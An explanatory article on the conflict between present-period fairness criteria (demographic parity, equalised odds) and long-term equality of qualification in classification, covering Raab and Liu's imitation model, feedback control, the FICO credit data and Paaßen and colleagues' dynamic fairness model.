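# Fair decisions now or equal qualification later: the conflict between present-period and long-term fairness in classification

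## Two things a fair classifier might make equal

Fairness in classification is a branch of machine learning research, with older roots in economics and educational testing, that studies rules for accepting or refusing people. Banks, employers and universities use such rules. Researchers want to know when a rule treats groups as equals, usually groups that anti-discrimination law protects. Most of their definitions concern decisions at the time the institution makes them. For example, a definition might require the institution to accept the same share of each group, or to make mistakes about each group equally often. Requirements of this kind are conditions of present-period fairness.

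Decisions also change people. Borrowers build a credit record by repaying loans and damage it by defaulting. A pupil who sees no chance of a university place may stop working for it. A rule can therefore be judged by how it affects groups over time. In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu (2021) define long-term fairness as equality between groups, over time, in the underlying qualities that cause unequal outcomes, such as the ability to repay. A rule can meet a present-period condition every year without ever making the groups equally qualified, and a rule that would make them equally qualified may have to break that condition along the way. The dispute is about which goal should take priority if they conflict.

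### Classifiers, scores and cut-offs

A classifier is a function that takes what an institution can observe about a person and returns a decision, here either "accept" or "refuse". Statisticians write X for the observed features (income, credit history), Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the decision. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that rises with the chance of a good outcome, and then apply a threshold policy, which accepts everyone whose score is above a cut-off. The policy is group-blind if it uses one cut-off for everyone and group-specific if each group has its own.

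*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that an institution that wants only to minimise the cost of its mistakes can generally do no better than to apply a cut-off to the probability of a good outcome. If wrongly accepting someone costs as much as wrongly rejecting someone, the cut-off is one half. In the chapter's lending example, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. At that ratio, the lender breaks even on applicants whose chance of repaying is six in seven, or about 86%, so the cut-off lies there.

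### Three conditions, and an example with two groups

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the acceptance rate is the same in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B). It does not depend on who is qualified. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two conditions that take qualification into account. Equalised odds requires qualified people to have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and requires the same separately for unqualified people. Equal opportunity is weaker and applies the requirement only to qualified people.

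Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of people in group A are qualified but only 30% in group B. A classifier that never errs accepts 60 of every 100 people in A and 30 of every 100 in B, so it satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. To reach parity, the institution could accept 60 from each group, including 30 unqualified people from B, or it could accept 30 from each and turn away half of the qualified people in A.

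| Per 100 people in each group | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the qualified | 60 | 30 | fails | holds | holds |
| Accept 60 from each | 60 | 60, of whom 30 unqualified | holds | holds | fails |
| Accept 30 from each | 30, with 30 qualified refused | 30 | holds | fails | fails |

Accepting 60 people from each group breaks equalised odds, because unqualified people in group B have a 43% chance of acceptance (30 in 70) and those in group A have none. It still satisfies equal opportunity, because every qualified person in both groups is accepted.

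A parity requirement doesn't by itself determine whether an institution will accept more people from group B or fewer from group A. In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) work out which an institution would choose if it must satisfy parity and otherwise wants the highest return. With groups of equal size, it accepts unqualified people from group B if a qualified person brings in at least as much as an unqualified one costs. Otherwise, it refuses qualified people from group A. The lender whose defaults cost six times its gains would do the latter. Counting the gain from each repaid loan as one unit, it earns 90 units by accepting exactly the qualified people, earns 60 by accepting 30 people from each group, and loses 90 by accepting 60 from each.

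Better prediction would not remove the clash between parity and equalised odds. Write t for the share of qualified people that a classifier accepts and f for the share of unqualified people. Under equalised odds both numbers are the same in the two groups, and a group with qualification rate s has acceptance rate t·s + f·(1 − s). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

difference in acceptance rates = (t − f) × difference in qualification rates.

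A classifier that accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified thus accepts 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a difference of 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. The difference disappears only if t equals f, so that decisions don't depend on qualification, or if the groups are equally qualified. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues prove the same result for scores. If the groups became equally qualified, an institution could satisfy both parity and equalised odds, which would end much of the disagreement between their supporters.

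Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever qualification rates differ between groups, and that it lets an institution choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the acceptance rates match. The textbook adds that a company that hires carelessly from group B will later find that those hires did worse, giving the group a bad track record that the company itself produced.

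### Qualification that changes

The standard account of classification cannot account for that last remark. As Barocas and colleagues point out, it treats the population as a fixed distribution over X and Y, so nothing the institution does based on X can influence Y. They note that this assumption often fails. For example, a prediction that a student may drop out can prompt help that keeps the student enrolled.

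A latent variable is a property that causes differences in outcomes but that the classifier cannot observe directly. In the lending example, it is whether an applicant would repay. The credit score is only evidence of this, so the example's infallible classifier is fictional. A group's qualification rate is the share of its members who are truly qualified, and the qualification gap is the difference between two groups' rates, which is 30 points in the example. The people counted in a group's rate can change over time. Mouzannar and colleagues observe that in university admissions, next year's applicants are the ones who respond to this year's policy.

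None of the three policies in the table changes the qualification gap by itself. Immediately after the decisions, group A is still 60% qualified and group B 30%. The same decisions can then close or widen the gap, depending on the response rule, which is the assumption about how acceptance and refusal change later qualification. If the 30 unqualified people accepted from group B all learn on the job what they lacked, group B rises to 60% and the gap closes. If instead nobody learns anything, and ten of the qualified people in group B stop keeping up their qualification because they have seen that it makes no difference, group B falls to 20% and the gap widens to 40 points.

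Over many rounds, the groups' qualification rates may settle at an equilibrium, where they no longer change. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out. Suppose that each year, in both groups and whatever the institution does, one in ten unqualified people become qualified and one in ten qualified people lapse. Group A's rate goes from 60% to 58% and then 56.4%, while group B's goes from 30% to 34% and then 37.2%. The gap shrinks by a fifth each year, and both rates approach 50%, where equal numbers move in each direction. This equilibrium is stable because a group pushed up to 55% would drift back, and it is the only one, so both groups must end up there. Other response rules have several stable equilibria, so two groups that start with different rates can settle at different rates, even though their members respond to decisions in exactly the same way.

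### From non-discrimination to ends and means

Economists studied this question before computer scientists did. In 1993, Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury asked whether affirmative action would remove employers' negative stereotypes about a group or entrench them. The subject took hold in machine learning in 2018, when Liu, Dean and colleagues published *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. (Lydia Liu, the first author, is not the Yang Liu who wrote with Raab.) They challenged what they called the conventional wisdom that fairness criteria promote the long-term well-being of the groups they are meant to protect. They followed a lender's decisions through one round of consequences and showed that both demographic parity and equal opportunity could raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

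Mouzannar and colleagues, including Nathan Srebro, who had helped to define equalised odds two years earlier, turned the doubt into a claim about the purpose of non-discrimination. They wrote that "non-discrimination is rarely a goal in and of itself" and that people tacitly expect it to benefit society. They noted that a society whose groups are already indistinguishable does not need a non-discrimination rule, which suggested to them that the rule is intended to make the difference between groups disappear. They called this effect social equality, and defined a policy as equalising if the distance between the two groups' qualification rates tends to zero from every starting point.

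They acknowledge that the inference is conditional. If one accepts social equality as the purpose, one has to ask whether affirmative action leads there. They give no reason to accept that purpose to a reader who thinks an institution owes its current applicants equal treatment, whatever society looks like in thirty years. They also took demographic parity as their archetype of non-discrimination, and it is easier to see demographic parity as only a means to an end than to see a rule against refusing qualified people that way.

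Three years later Raab and Liu grouped nearly all the earlier definitions under the name normative present fairness. The group covers statistical conditions like the three above, rules about treating similar individuals alike, guarantees about people's preferences, and causal definitions. In their view, researchers using these definitions had ignored how a population responds to a new policy. They contrasted present fairness with long-term fairness, the "asymptotic equality of latent variables". They observed that present fairness "may actively combat it", and described this as a tension between ends and means. In their model, a lender can satisfy equalised odds in every round while the qualification gap lasts for ever.

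The phrase describes a real problem, but it also biases the question, because calling present-period fairness a means assumes that its value lies in its effects. Raab and Liu proved theorems about one model and ran simulations of it, and they themselves wrote of a "potential incompatibility". Their results show that the conflict can occur, but how often it does has to be learned from observation.

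### Other uses of "long-term fairness"

Researchers use "long-term fairness" to mean quite different things. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang, Yang Liu and colleagues (2024), applies the phrase to nearly everything outside the single-decision setting and sorts the definitions into four families.

One family of fairness definitions concerns effort. A classifier satisfies bounded-effort fairness if the same share of each group is refused now but could cross the cut-off with limited effort. Equal improvability, a related definition, compares the share of refused people in each group who could do so. The two definitions can disagree because they use different denominators. In the running example, the perfect classifier refuses 40 people from group A and 70 from group B. If ten of those refused in each group could qualify with limited effort,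 bounded-effort fairness holds, since they make up 10% of each group, but equal improvability fails, since they make up 25% of the refused in group A and 14% in group B.

Cumulative group fairness applies the present-period conditions over many rounds. Some researchers add up the violations of a condition such as demographic parity over all rounds and keep the sum small. Others require that the two groups collect about the same total reward. This usage is the most likely to mislead, because a classifier can meet either requirement without changing the latent variable. A bank that accepts 60% of each group every year satisfies demographic parity in every round, even if the qualified share of group B stays at 30%.

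Even within this family, a classifier can meet a condition every year without meeting it overall. The survey credits this difficulty to Xu and co-authors. Suppose a bank accepts 90% of qualified applicants in a good year and 10% in a bad one, with no difference between groups, so equal opportunity holds in both years. If group A has 100 qualified applicants in the good year and 10 in the bad, and group B has the reverse, the bank accepts 91 of the 110 qualified applicants from group A over the two years but only 19 of the 110 from group B. Xu and co-authors therefore add up each group's acceptances and qualified applicants over all years before dividing the first total by the second.

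Meritocratic fairness forbids an algorithm to favour a less qualified candidate over a more qualified one while it is still learning how qualified they are. Some versions compare long-run rewards instead. Causal definitions are closest to what Raab and Liu mean, particularly K-step tier balancing, which requires the hidden causes that carry the influence of past decisions forward to be statistically independent of group membership after K rounds of decisions. Like Raab and Liu's definition, it applies to the latent variable, but it must be met after K rounds rather than in the limit.

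The survey treats delayed impact as a separate setting, where "long-term" takes on another meaning. Liu and colleagues use "long-term improvement" to mean a rise in one group's mean score after one round. To calculate the change, they multiply the share of the group at each score x by the probability of acceptance at x and the expected change in score for someone accepted at x, then add the results across all scores. This sum doesn't compare the groups, so a policy can improve both groups' mean scores and still widen the gap between them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method in which the user specifies one or more measures of delayed effect and the algorithm seeks a classifier that keeps each within bounds. It mentions that some applications may need both long-term and static fairness, but leaves experiments on that case to later work. Gohar and colleagues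 list the tension between fairness now and fairness over an extended period among the field's open problems.

### The credit-score data behind many of the curves

Papers on both sides of the dispute use the same dataset, which most of them call the FICO data after the company that sells the best-known American credit score. It comes from a study that Congress ordered in 2003 and the Federal Reserve Board published as its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The Board obtained records from 30 June 2003 for a representative random sample of 301,536 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies. The scores are TransUnion's own TransRisk scores. Hardt and colleagues refer to a sample of 301,536 scores, but that is the number of people, and about a fifth of them had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Black and younger people were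 among those less likely to have one.

The Board drew the same people's records again on 31 December 2004 to see how they had paid in the 18 months since the previous draw. It classed a person as "bad" if any account had gone 90 days or more overdue or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection. It got data on race from the Social Security Administration, whose form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other" before 1981. For people who had applied only before then, the Board used a statistical model to estimate who would have ticked Hispanic, Asian or Native American if those boxes had existed.

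The file researchers can download is much less detailed. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), which still relies on it, lists its contents: for each racial group, the number of people, the distribution of scores across bins, and the percentage of bad outcomes in each bin. According to the textbook, 174,047 people have both a score and an outcome, of whom 133,165 are white, 18,274 black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. The file has no individual records, so researchers can't use it to train a new score and can only move the cut-offs on the old one.

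Hardt and colleagues calculated how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under each present-period condition if it broke even when 82% of borrowers repaid. The lender kept 99.3% with a single cut-off for everybody, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. They acknowledge simplifying by counting a default on any account as a failure. The rate of such defaults was about 18% for someone at the usual cut-off score of 620, while the chance of default on one new loan was nearer 2%. They also found that the score predicts default less accurately for minority groups than for white borrowers, and that under a single cut-off black people who would not default are much less likely to qualify for a loan than white people who would not. In Raab and Liu's model a single cut-off automatically satisfies equalised odds because they assume that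 equally qualified people have the same spread of scores in every group, which the credit data do not support.

The file provides only a starting point for studying long-run effects. It has one score per person, from one date, and one outcome 18 months later. It contains no later scores, no lender that changed its cut-off, and no record of how applicants reacted to acceptance or refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore had to assume that a borrower's score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after default and, in their main model, that the scores of people who are refused don't change on average. Every long-run curve that starts from these data is likewise a simulation, in which everything after the 2003 data on real Americans comes from the modeller's response rule.

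## The case for judging a policy by where qualification settles

The strongest argument for judging a policy by where it leads comes from Raab and Liu's response rule, under which people copy whichever of their peers seem to be doing well. They consider groups that differ only in their initial qualification rates. Becoming qualified is equally hard in every group, and the bank's score is equally informative about everyone. Under a single cut-off, every difference between the groups' outcomes then comes from the difference in their qualification rates and would disappear with it. If that gap persists, one group does worse forever only because of its starting rate.

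Another argument is that a rule that closes the gap makes itself unnecessary, whereas one that compensates for the gap must continue until it closes. Raab's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem* (2024), returns to the model and calls the gap-closing kind of intervention "self-abating". The underlying worry, now common in the field, is that fairness imposed in each round may fail over the whole period, or even harm the disadvantaged group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes this as a central finding.

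### A bank that retrains and people who imitate

In Raab and Liu's example, a regional bank offers a standard loan to several isolated communities, and everyone applies in every round. Equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in every community.

Each round has two steps. In the first, the bank retrains its classifier on the whole population and picks the single cut-off φ that earns it the most. That cut-off satisfies

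q₁(φ) / q₀(φ) = ξ × (1 − s̄) / s̄,

where q₁ and q₀ give how common a score is among qualified and unqualified people, s̄ is the qualification rate of the whole population, and ξ is the bank's loss from a wrong acceptance divided by its loss from a wrong refusal. The groups' separate rates don't appear. When the overall rate rises, a middling score is more likely to belong to a qualified person, so the bank lowers the cut-off.

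In the second step, people look around their own community and decide whether to be qualified in the next round. They can't see the bank's rule and judge by examples. Someone whose friend built up a credit history, got a loan and now runs a small business may do the same. Someone whose neighbours get loans without being able to repay them, and seem to prosper, may conclude that qualification is a waste of effort. Raab and Liu describe this with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which economists had earlier derived from imitation of this kind. If s is a group's qualification rate now, its rate in the next round is

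s′ = s × W₁ / (s × W₁ + (1 − s) × W₀).

W₁ is the average payoff of being qualified, with the payoffs after acceptance and after refusal each weighted by its probability. W₀ is the same average for being unqualified. The payoffs measure how readily others copy a choice, so a neighbour's apparent success counts even if it won't last.

### Why a single cut-off preserves the gap

The equation becomes simpler in terms of odds. A group's odds of being qualified are s / (1 − s), so a rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. The share of the group that is unqualified in the next round is (1 − s) × W₀ divided by the same denominator as before. Dividing the qualified share by the unqualified share cancels that denominator and leaves

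new odds = old odds × W₁ / W₀.

Because a single cut-off satisfies equalised odds here, W₁ and W₀ are the same in every group. Each round therefore multiplies every group's odds of qualification by the same number, so the ratio between two groups' odds never changes.

If 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, their odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If W₁/W₀ is 1.2 in some round, the odds rise to 1.8 and 0.51, or rates of about 64% and 34%. Both groups have improved, but the ratio is still 3.5. The gap in percentage points can shrink when both rates get close to 100% or zero (at the same ratio, when group A is at 95%, group B is at 84%), but it can't close while each group has both qualified and unqualified people.

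Raab and Liu's Theorem 5 shows that groups with unequal qualification rates never become exactly equal in a finite number of rounds. Theorem 10 shows that an initial gap also doesn't vanish in the limit if the population settles at an equilibrium where being qualified and being unqualified are equally advantageous. Theorem 13 shows that policies with a cut-off for each group satisfy equalised odds only if all the cut-offs are the same. Corollary 13.1 combines these results to show that equalised odds doesn't guarantee long-term fairness in this model.

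The odds calculation supports a somewhat stronger claim, that under this response rule any policy satisfying equalised odds leaves the odds ratio unchanged, whether or not it maximises profit or uses a single cut-off. The bank affects a group's payoffs only through the rates at which it accepts the group's qualified and unqualified members, and equalised odds by definition makes those rates the same across groups. Equal opportunity has the same effect in the model, because giving qualified people the same chance of acceptance in every group requires a common cut-off when their scores have the same spread in every group.

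Equilibrium does not correct the gap between the groups. Their qualification rates stop changing when W₁ equals W₀. Both depend on the cut-off, which depends on the overall rate, so this condition determines the overall rate but not each group's rate. If the stable overall rate is 43% and the groups are the same size, they can both settle at 43%, or one can settle at 60% and the other at 26%. The overall rate returns to its stable level after a disturbance, but a change that affects only the gap persists.

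The bank also can't close the gap by temporarily lowering the cut-off for everyone. Raab and Liu show that after a small temporary reduction the population returns to its earlier state, and they suggest that a lasting change would probably require a large reduction. But even a large reduction seems unable to close the gap, because any common cut-off multiplies both groups' odds by the same number and so leaves the odds ratio unchanged. If the population returns to the same overall rate, it also returns to the same gap.

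### Four policies from the same starting point

For the main simulation, Raab and Liu used two groups of equal size. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for qualified people and on −1 for unqualified people. An accepted person receives a payoff of 1.0 if qualified and 5.5 if not. A refused person receives 0.5 if qualified and 0.1 if not. The bank's payoffs lead it to accept anyone with a better than 44% chance of being qualified. Under these settings, the overall qualification rate has one stable value, about 43%, at which the bank accepts 83% of qualified and 15% of unqualified people. If the bank uses the same cut-off for both groups, groups that start at 60% and 30% qualified settle at roughly 58% and 28%.

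The paper compares four policies. One maximises the bank's return subject to demographic parity, and another applies the best single cut-off to every group. A third, called laissez-faire, gives each group the cut-off that earns the bank the most from that group. The paper's own proposal, feedback control, starts from the single cut-off and shifts it slightly for each group according to the current qualification gap. The paper presents the outcomes as flow diagrams. The table below shows one round, calculated from the published numbers, for groups at 60% and 30%, along with the long-run result for the gap.

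| Policy | Accepted (A, B) | Qualified people accepted (A, B) | Present-period condition met | Rates after one round (A, B) | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 49%, 49% | 75%, 93% | demographic parity | 69%, 20% | widens |
| One cut-off | 57%, 37% | 84%, 84% | equalised odds | 59%, 29% | persists |
| Feedback control | 59%, 35% | 86%, 83% | neither, until the gap closes | 57%, 31% | closes |
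| Separate best cut-offs | 64%, 29% | 91%, 75% | neither, until the gap closes | 50%, 38% | closes |

The qualification gap persists under the two policies that satisfy a present-period condition and closes under the two that satisfy none. Parity does worst, because to accept equal shares of the two groups, the bank has to take 30% of the unqualified people in group B but only 9% of those in group A. Being unqualified is then very well rewarded in B and poorly rewarded in A, and people in each group copy whatever is better rewarded. According to Raab, the population ends with almost everyone qualified in one group and almost no one in the other, while the subsidy that parity requires keeps growing. Raab and Liu call this outcome a patronising equilibrium, a term they take from the economists Coate and Loury.

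Parity in this model does not last even until the next retraining. If the bank kept its cut-offs after the first round, when the qualification rates have moved to 69% and 20%, it would accept 54% of group A and 42% of group B. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives a general limit on how much the difference in acceptance rates can grow in this way. For two groups, each group contributes the change in its qualification rate times the difference between the acceptance rates of its qualified and unqualified members, and the limit is the sum of the two contributions. In tests on the replicator model, the limit was very close to the simulated change when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, as they do here.

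Separate cut-offs work quickly because the bank judges each group by its own qualification rate, so each group's rate moves towards 43% independently of the other's. In the meantime, a qualified person has a 91% chance of a loan in group A and a 75% chance in group B.

Reaching equality in this simulation also lowers group A's qualification rate from 60% to 43%, because the payoffs make 43% the only stable overall rate. Neither successful policy helps a supporter of equal qualification who also wants more people to be qualified.

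### A higher bar for the less qualified group

Feedback control is the policy that Raab and Liu recommend considering, and its direction is easy to get wrong. Their formula for any number of groups (Equation 26) contains a long bracketed sum, which by another identity in their appendix is simply the group's qualification rate minus the overall rate. The formula therefore reduces to

change in a group's cut-off = −ε × (s − s̄) / (s × (1 − s)),

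where s is the group's rate and ε is a positive number that sets the strength of the intervention. For a group below the average, s − s̄ is negative and the change is positive. The bank raises the bar for the less qualified group and lowers it for the more qualified one. At 60% and 30%, with ε at 0.1 as in the simulation, group A's cut-off falls by 0.06 of a standard deviation and group B's rises by 0.07. (In the dissertation, Raab prints the two-group formula with the opposite sign. The surrounding text, however, describes a shift from the single cut-off towards the separate best cut-offs, which are stricter for the less qualified group, so it agrees with the 2021 paper.)

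Near any stable equilibrium in this model, lowering the cut-off discourages qualification. Suppose the overall qualification rate rises slightly above its stable level, and the bank responds by lowering the cut-off. Because the equilibrium is stable, the rate must fall back, so the lower cut-off must make qualifying less attractive relative to not qualifying. To raise group B's qualification rate, the bank must therefore be stricter with that group.

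Present and long-term fairness conflict most sharply here because the correction that closes the gap disadvantages the group that is behind, whereas someone who cares about equal treatment today would expect a correction to favour that group. In this model, the bank refuses loans to qualified members of group B who would have got them under the single cut-off, and who would still get them if they belonged to group A. The correction also relies on group-specific cut-offs, which discrimination law may forbid. The harm in each round is small and fades as the gap closes. Qualified people have an 83% chance of acceptance in group B, against 86% in group A. With these payoffs, the gap shrinks by about an eighth each round, so it takes about 26 rounds to fall from 30 points to below one. The model doesn't specify how long a round is, but if each one stands for a year of retraining and imitation,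 the people the bank refuses at the beginning may not be the ones who benefit at the end.

To soften this, Raab and Liu suggest that the bank can combine feedback control with a reduction in both groups' cut-offs, large enough that everyone the single cut-off would have accepted still gets a loan. In the example, this would return group B's cut-off to where it was and lower group A's by 0.13. No one could then complain of being refused a loan that the single cut-off would have given them, but members of group B could still complain that group A's cut-off is lower.

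After one round with the remedy, the qualification rates are about 55% for group A and 29% for group B, compared with 59% and 29% under the single cut-off. Group B is where it would have been anyway, and the gap has narrowed only because the easier cut-off discouraged group A. In the next round, the bank faces a less qualified population and sets a higher single cut-off than it would have if it had never intervened. The promise that nobody loses an acceptance therefore holds within each round, compared with the single cut-off for that round's population, but not across rounds.

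### How much depends on the payoffs

In the main simulation, an accepted person who can't repay receives more than five times as much as an accepted person who can. This extreme gap helps explain why parity fails so badly. Accepting more unqualified people from group B makes being unqualified more attractive to everyone else in the group.

The result assumes some advantage of this kind, though. If the bar is so low that the bank accepts everybody, unqualified people must do better than qualified people, or the model has no stable equilibrium with both kinds of people in it. This is because W₁ − W₀ can rise and then fall as the bar goes up but, as Raab and Liu prove, can't turn upwards again. A stable equilibrium lies where the curve crosses zero on the way up, so the curve has to start below zero. The lasting gap therefore requires that people who get loans they can't repay appear, to those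 around them, to do better than people who qualified. That may be true where qualifying is hard and failure is difficult to see. It is less obvious for loans, since a default damages the borrower's credit record.

The paper's appendix gives two other sets of payoffs, with diagrams but little analysis. In the first, an accepted unqualified person receives 1.5 and an accepted qualified person 1.0. These payoffs imply a stable overall rate of about 87% and an unstable one, a tipping point, at about 10%. Under a single cut-off, groups that start at 60% and 30% settle at about 93% and 80%, and the odds ratio between them stays at 3.5. Parity fails here too, but more slowly. The rates climb to about 81% and 44% over the first four rounds. Group B's rate then peaks near 46% and starts to decline, because the bank's cut-off for the group has become so low that its members no longer gain by becoming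 qualified. So the 5.5 exaggerates parity's failure but isn't its only cause.

With the same payoffs, separate cut-offs, which closed the gap in the main simulation, can leave the disadvantaged group much worse off than a single cut-off. Suppose group B starts with 5% of its members qualified, which is below the tipping point. If the bank bases group B's cut-off on that rate, the cut-off is so high that hardly anyone in the group gains by qualifying, and the group's rate falls to zero. A single cut-off, based on the higher combined rate of the two groups, would raise group B's rate to about 75%.

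With the remaining payoffs, a qualified person receives 1.5 if accepted, while an unqualified person receives 0.5 whether accepted or refused. Leniency now encourages qualification. To make feedback control work, Raab and Liu make ε negative, so that the bank lowers the bar for the less qualified group, as in the usual idea of affirmative action. No mixture of qualified and unqualified people is stable, and the tipping point is at an overall qualification rate of about 47%. With separate cut-offs, group A rises from 60% to full qualification and group B falls from 30% to none, the largest possible gap. With a single cut-off, both groups move in the same direction. Their combined rate of 45% is just below the tipping point, so both decline towards zero.

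That last case also satisfies Raab and Liu's definition of long-term fairness, because two groups with no qualified members have equal qualification rates. This is a weakness in the goal, since anyone who judges policies by where qualification settles needs to care about the level of qualification as well as the gap between groups, and the definition covers only the gap.

The bank also needs to know which of these worlds it is in, because with the wrong sign, feedback control widens the gap it is meant to close. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, by Yin, Raab and colleagues, avoids specifying the response in advance. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out policies, observes how the population changes and learns which choices give the best total score over many rounds. Raab reports tests on groups built from US census data on income, with qualification rates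 that follow the replicator equation. The score rewarded accepting qualified people and staying close to demographic parity. A policy that optimised only the current round drove the two groups' qualification rates apart. Two learning algorithms brought both groups to higher rates that were closer together, but broke parity much more severely on the way. The largest violations on the plotted scales were 0.17 and 0.81, against 0.07 for the short-sighted policy. Raab acknowledges that this learning involves some "live experimentation" on the people affected.

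### How isolated the groups have to be

Raab and Liu argue that their assumptions are charitable because they make the groups as equal as possible, so any reasonable intervention that succeeds anywhere ought to succeed here. The assumptions are charitable about talent and the score, but much less so about contact between people, because nobody ever copies a member of another group. A group with few qualified people therefore has few examples of qualification to copy, which keeps its qualification rate low.

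The result disappears without imitation. In the appendix, Raab and Liu keep the bank but replace imitation with fixed probabilities, as in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. In every group, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 after acceptance and 0.2 after refusal, and a qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.8 after acceptance and 0.1 after refusal. The single cut-off still satisfies equalised odds, but the gap in qualification can't persist. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other start out qualified, the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 13 in one round. So equalised odds blocks equal qualification when a person's prospects depend on how many peers are already qualified, but not when they depend only on that person's own qualification and the bank's decision.

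Even under imitation, a little contact between groups may be enough to equalise qualification. Raab and Liu call strict isolation their most tenuous assumption and conjecture that fairly weak exchange between groups would lead to equal qualification in their main setting. They don't prove it, but a simple case shows why it is plausible. Suppose the two groups' qualification rates have settled at 58% and 28%, and that in each round one person in twenty in each group copies the qualification of a random member of the other group. The overall rate stays the same, so the bank doesn't move its cut-off and imitation within the groups changes nothing. The exchange shrinks the 30-point gap by a tenth each round, bringing it below one point after 33 rounds. The gap closes nearly as fast as under feedback control, and the bank satisfies equalised odds throughout.

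Raab and Liu define a group by its isolation, and they warn that race, sex and similar categories may not mark real boundaries between people who learn from one another. Their canonical examples are insular social groups and isolated communities. The theorem applies to a bank's black and white customers, or a university's male and female applicants, only to the extent that they copy only people in their own category. Raab and Liu also leave open whether policies that treat people differently by category might themselves create this isolation.

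Contact between the groups may not make them equal if one has even a slight advantage. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies a different model, designed to isolate the effects of chance and of social networks. When the groups have equal advantages, chance alone makes them unequal for a time, and they become equal again only on average. When one group has a very small "affinity" advantage, the inequality can last. The paper concludes that unfairness will always reappear, which leaves no final state of equality in which a corrective policy could safely be withdrawn.

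## The case for equal acceptance as the route to equal qualification

In Raab and Liu's simulation, demographic parity widened the qualification gap more than any other policy. Supporters of parity start from a different view, that acceptance itself makes people more qualified. A job trains the person who gets it, and a loan can become a business or savings that relatives and neighbours share. If they are right, a group that gets fewer acceptances will fall behind for that reason alone, and the obvious remedy is to accept the same share of each group. The institution would have to depart from equalised odds for a time, but once the groups were equally qualified, it could maintain parity without giving anything up.

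### An accurate classifier that shuts a group out

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, built a simple model with this result. An institution has n places for m applicants, each with a score, and the n applicants with the highest scores are by definition the ones who would succeed. The institution sees the scores and accepts exactly those people, so it never makes a mistake. It satisfies equalised odds, uses one cut-off for everybody and ignores group membership. The only common fairness condition it can break is demographic parity.

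Scores in each group follow an exponential distribution, in which most people score low and a few score very high. If a group's mean score is μ, the share of the group above a cut-off θ is exp(−θ/μ). After each round the mean changes:

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + β × acceptance rate.

Here α is the fraction of the score lost each round, and β is the gain from acceptance. For borrowers, α stands for living expenses, which reduce their ability to repay. Paaßen and colleagues also apply the equation to bail, where "acceptance" means release before trial. They suggest that detaining many people from one community cuts social ties and damages trust in the state, which leads to more crime.

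Their example has 100 people in the protected group, 200 others and 50 places, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. If the protected group starts with a mean of 1.5 and the others with a mean of 2, the cut-off that fills exactly 50 places is about 3.28, and 11% of the protected group and 19% of the others score above it. The protected group's mean then falls to 0.5 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.112 = 1.31, while the others' mean falls only to 1.97. In the next round, the protected group gets even fewer places.

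| Mean score after | Accurate classifier: protected group | Accurate classifier: others | Parity: protected group | Parity: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 round | 1.31 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.83 |
| 2 rounds | 1.11 | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| 4 rounds | 0.60 | 2.22 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| many rounds | 0 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Under the accurate classifier, the protected group ends with a mean of zero and no places. The other 200 people share the 50 places, an acceptance rate of 25%. Their mean settles at 2.5, where the 1.25 lost each round equals the 5 × 0.25 gained through acceptance. This state is stable, and any initial advantage for the larger group leads to it.

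Under parity, one person in six in each group gets a place. Both group means settle at 5/3, where the loss of 0.5 × 5/3 equals the gain of 5 × 1/6. The two groups then have the same distribution of scores, so the top sixths of the two groups together make up the top 50 people overall, and the classifier is accurate again. It is less accurate during the transition. In the first round, about five of the 50 places go to people outside the top 50.

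### Why parity can't fail in this model

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + β × difference in acceptance rates.

Parity makes the last term zero, so the gap in the example halves every round, whatever the distribution of scores. Without parity, the gap grows whenever the last term exceeds leakage, as in the first round of the example, where acceptances add 0.41 to the gap and leakage removes 0.25.

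The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumption that acceptance alone raises scores. A person who gets a place and fails adds as much to the group's mean as one who succeeds. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, a borrower who defaults loses points, so extra loans can harm the group that gets them. People in Paaßen and colleagues' model also don't decide whether to prepare, so a lower standard can't discourage them from preparing. Paaßen and colleagues call the model "not necessarily realistic" and claim only that contexts exist in which a perfect classifier preserves inequality.

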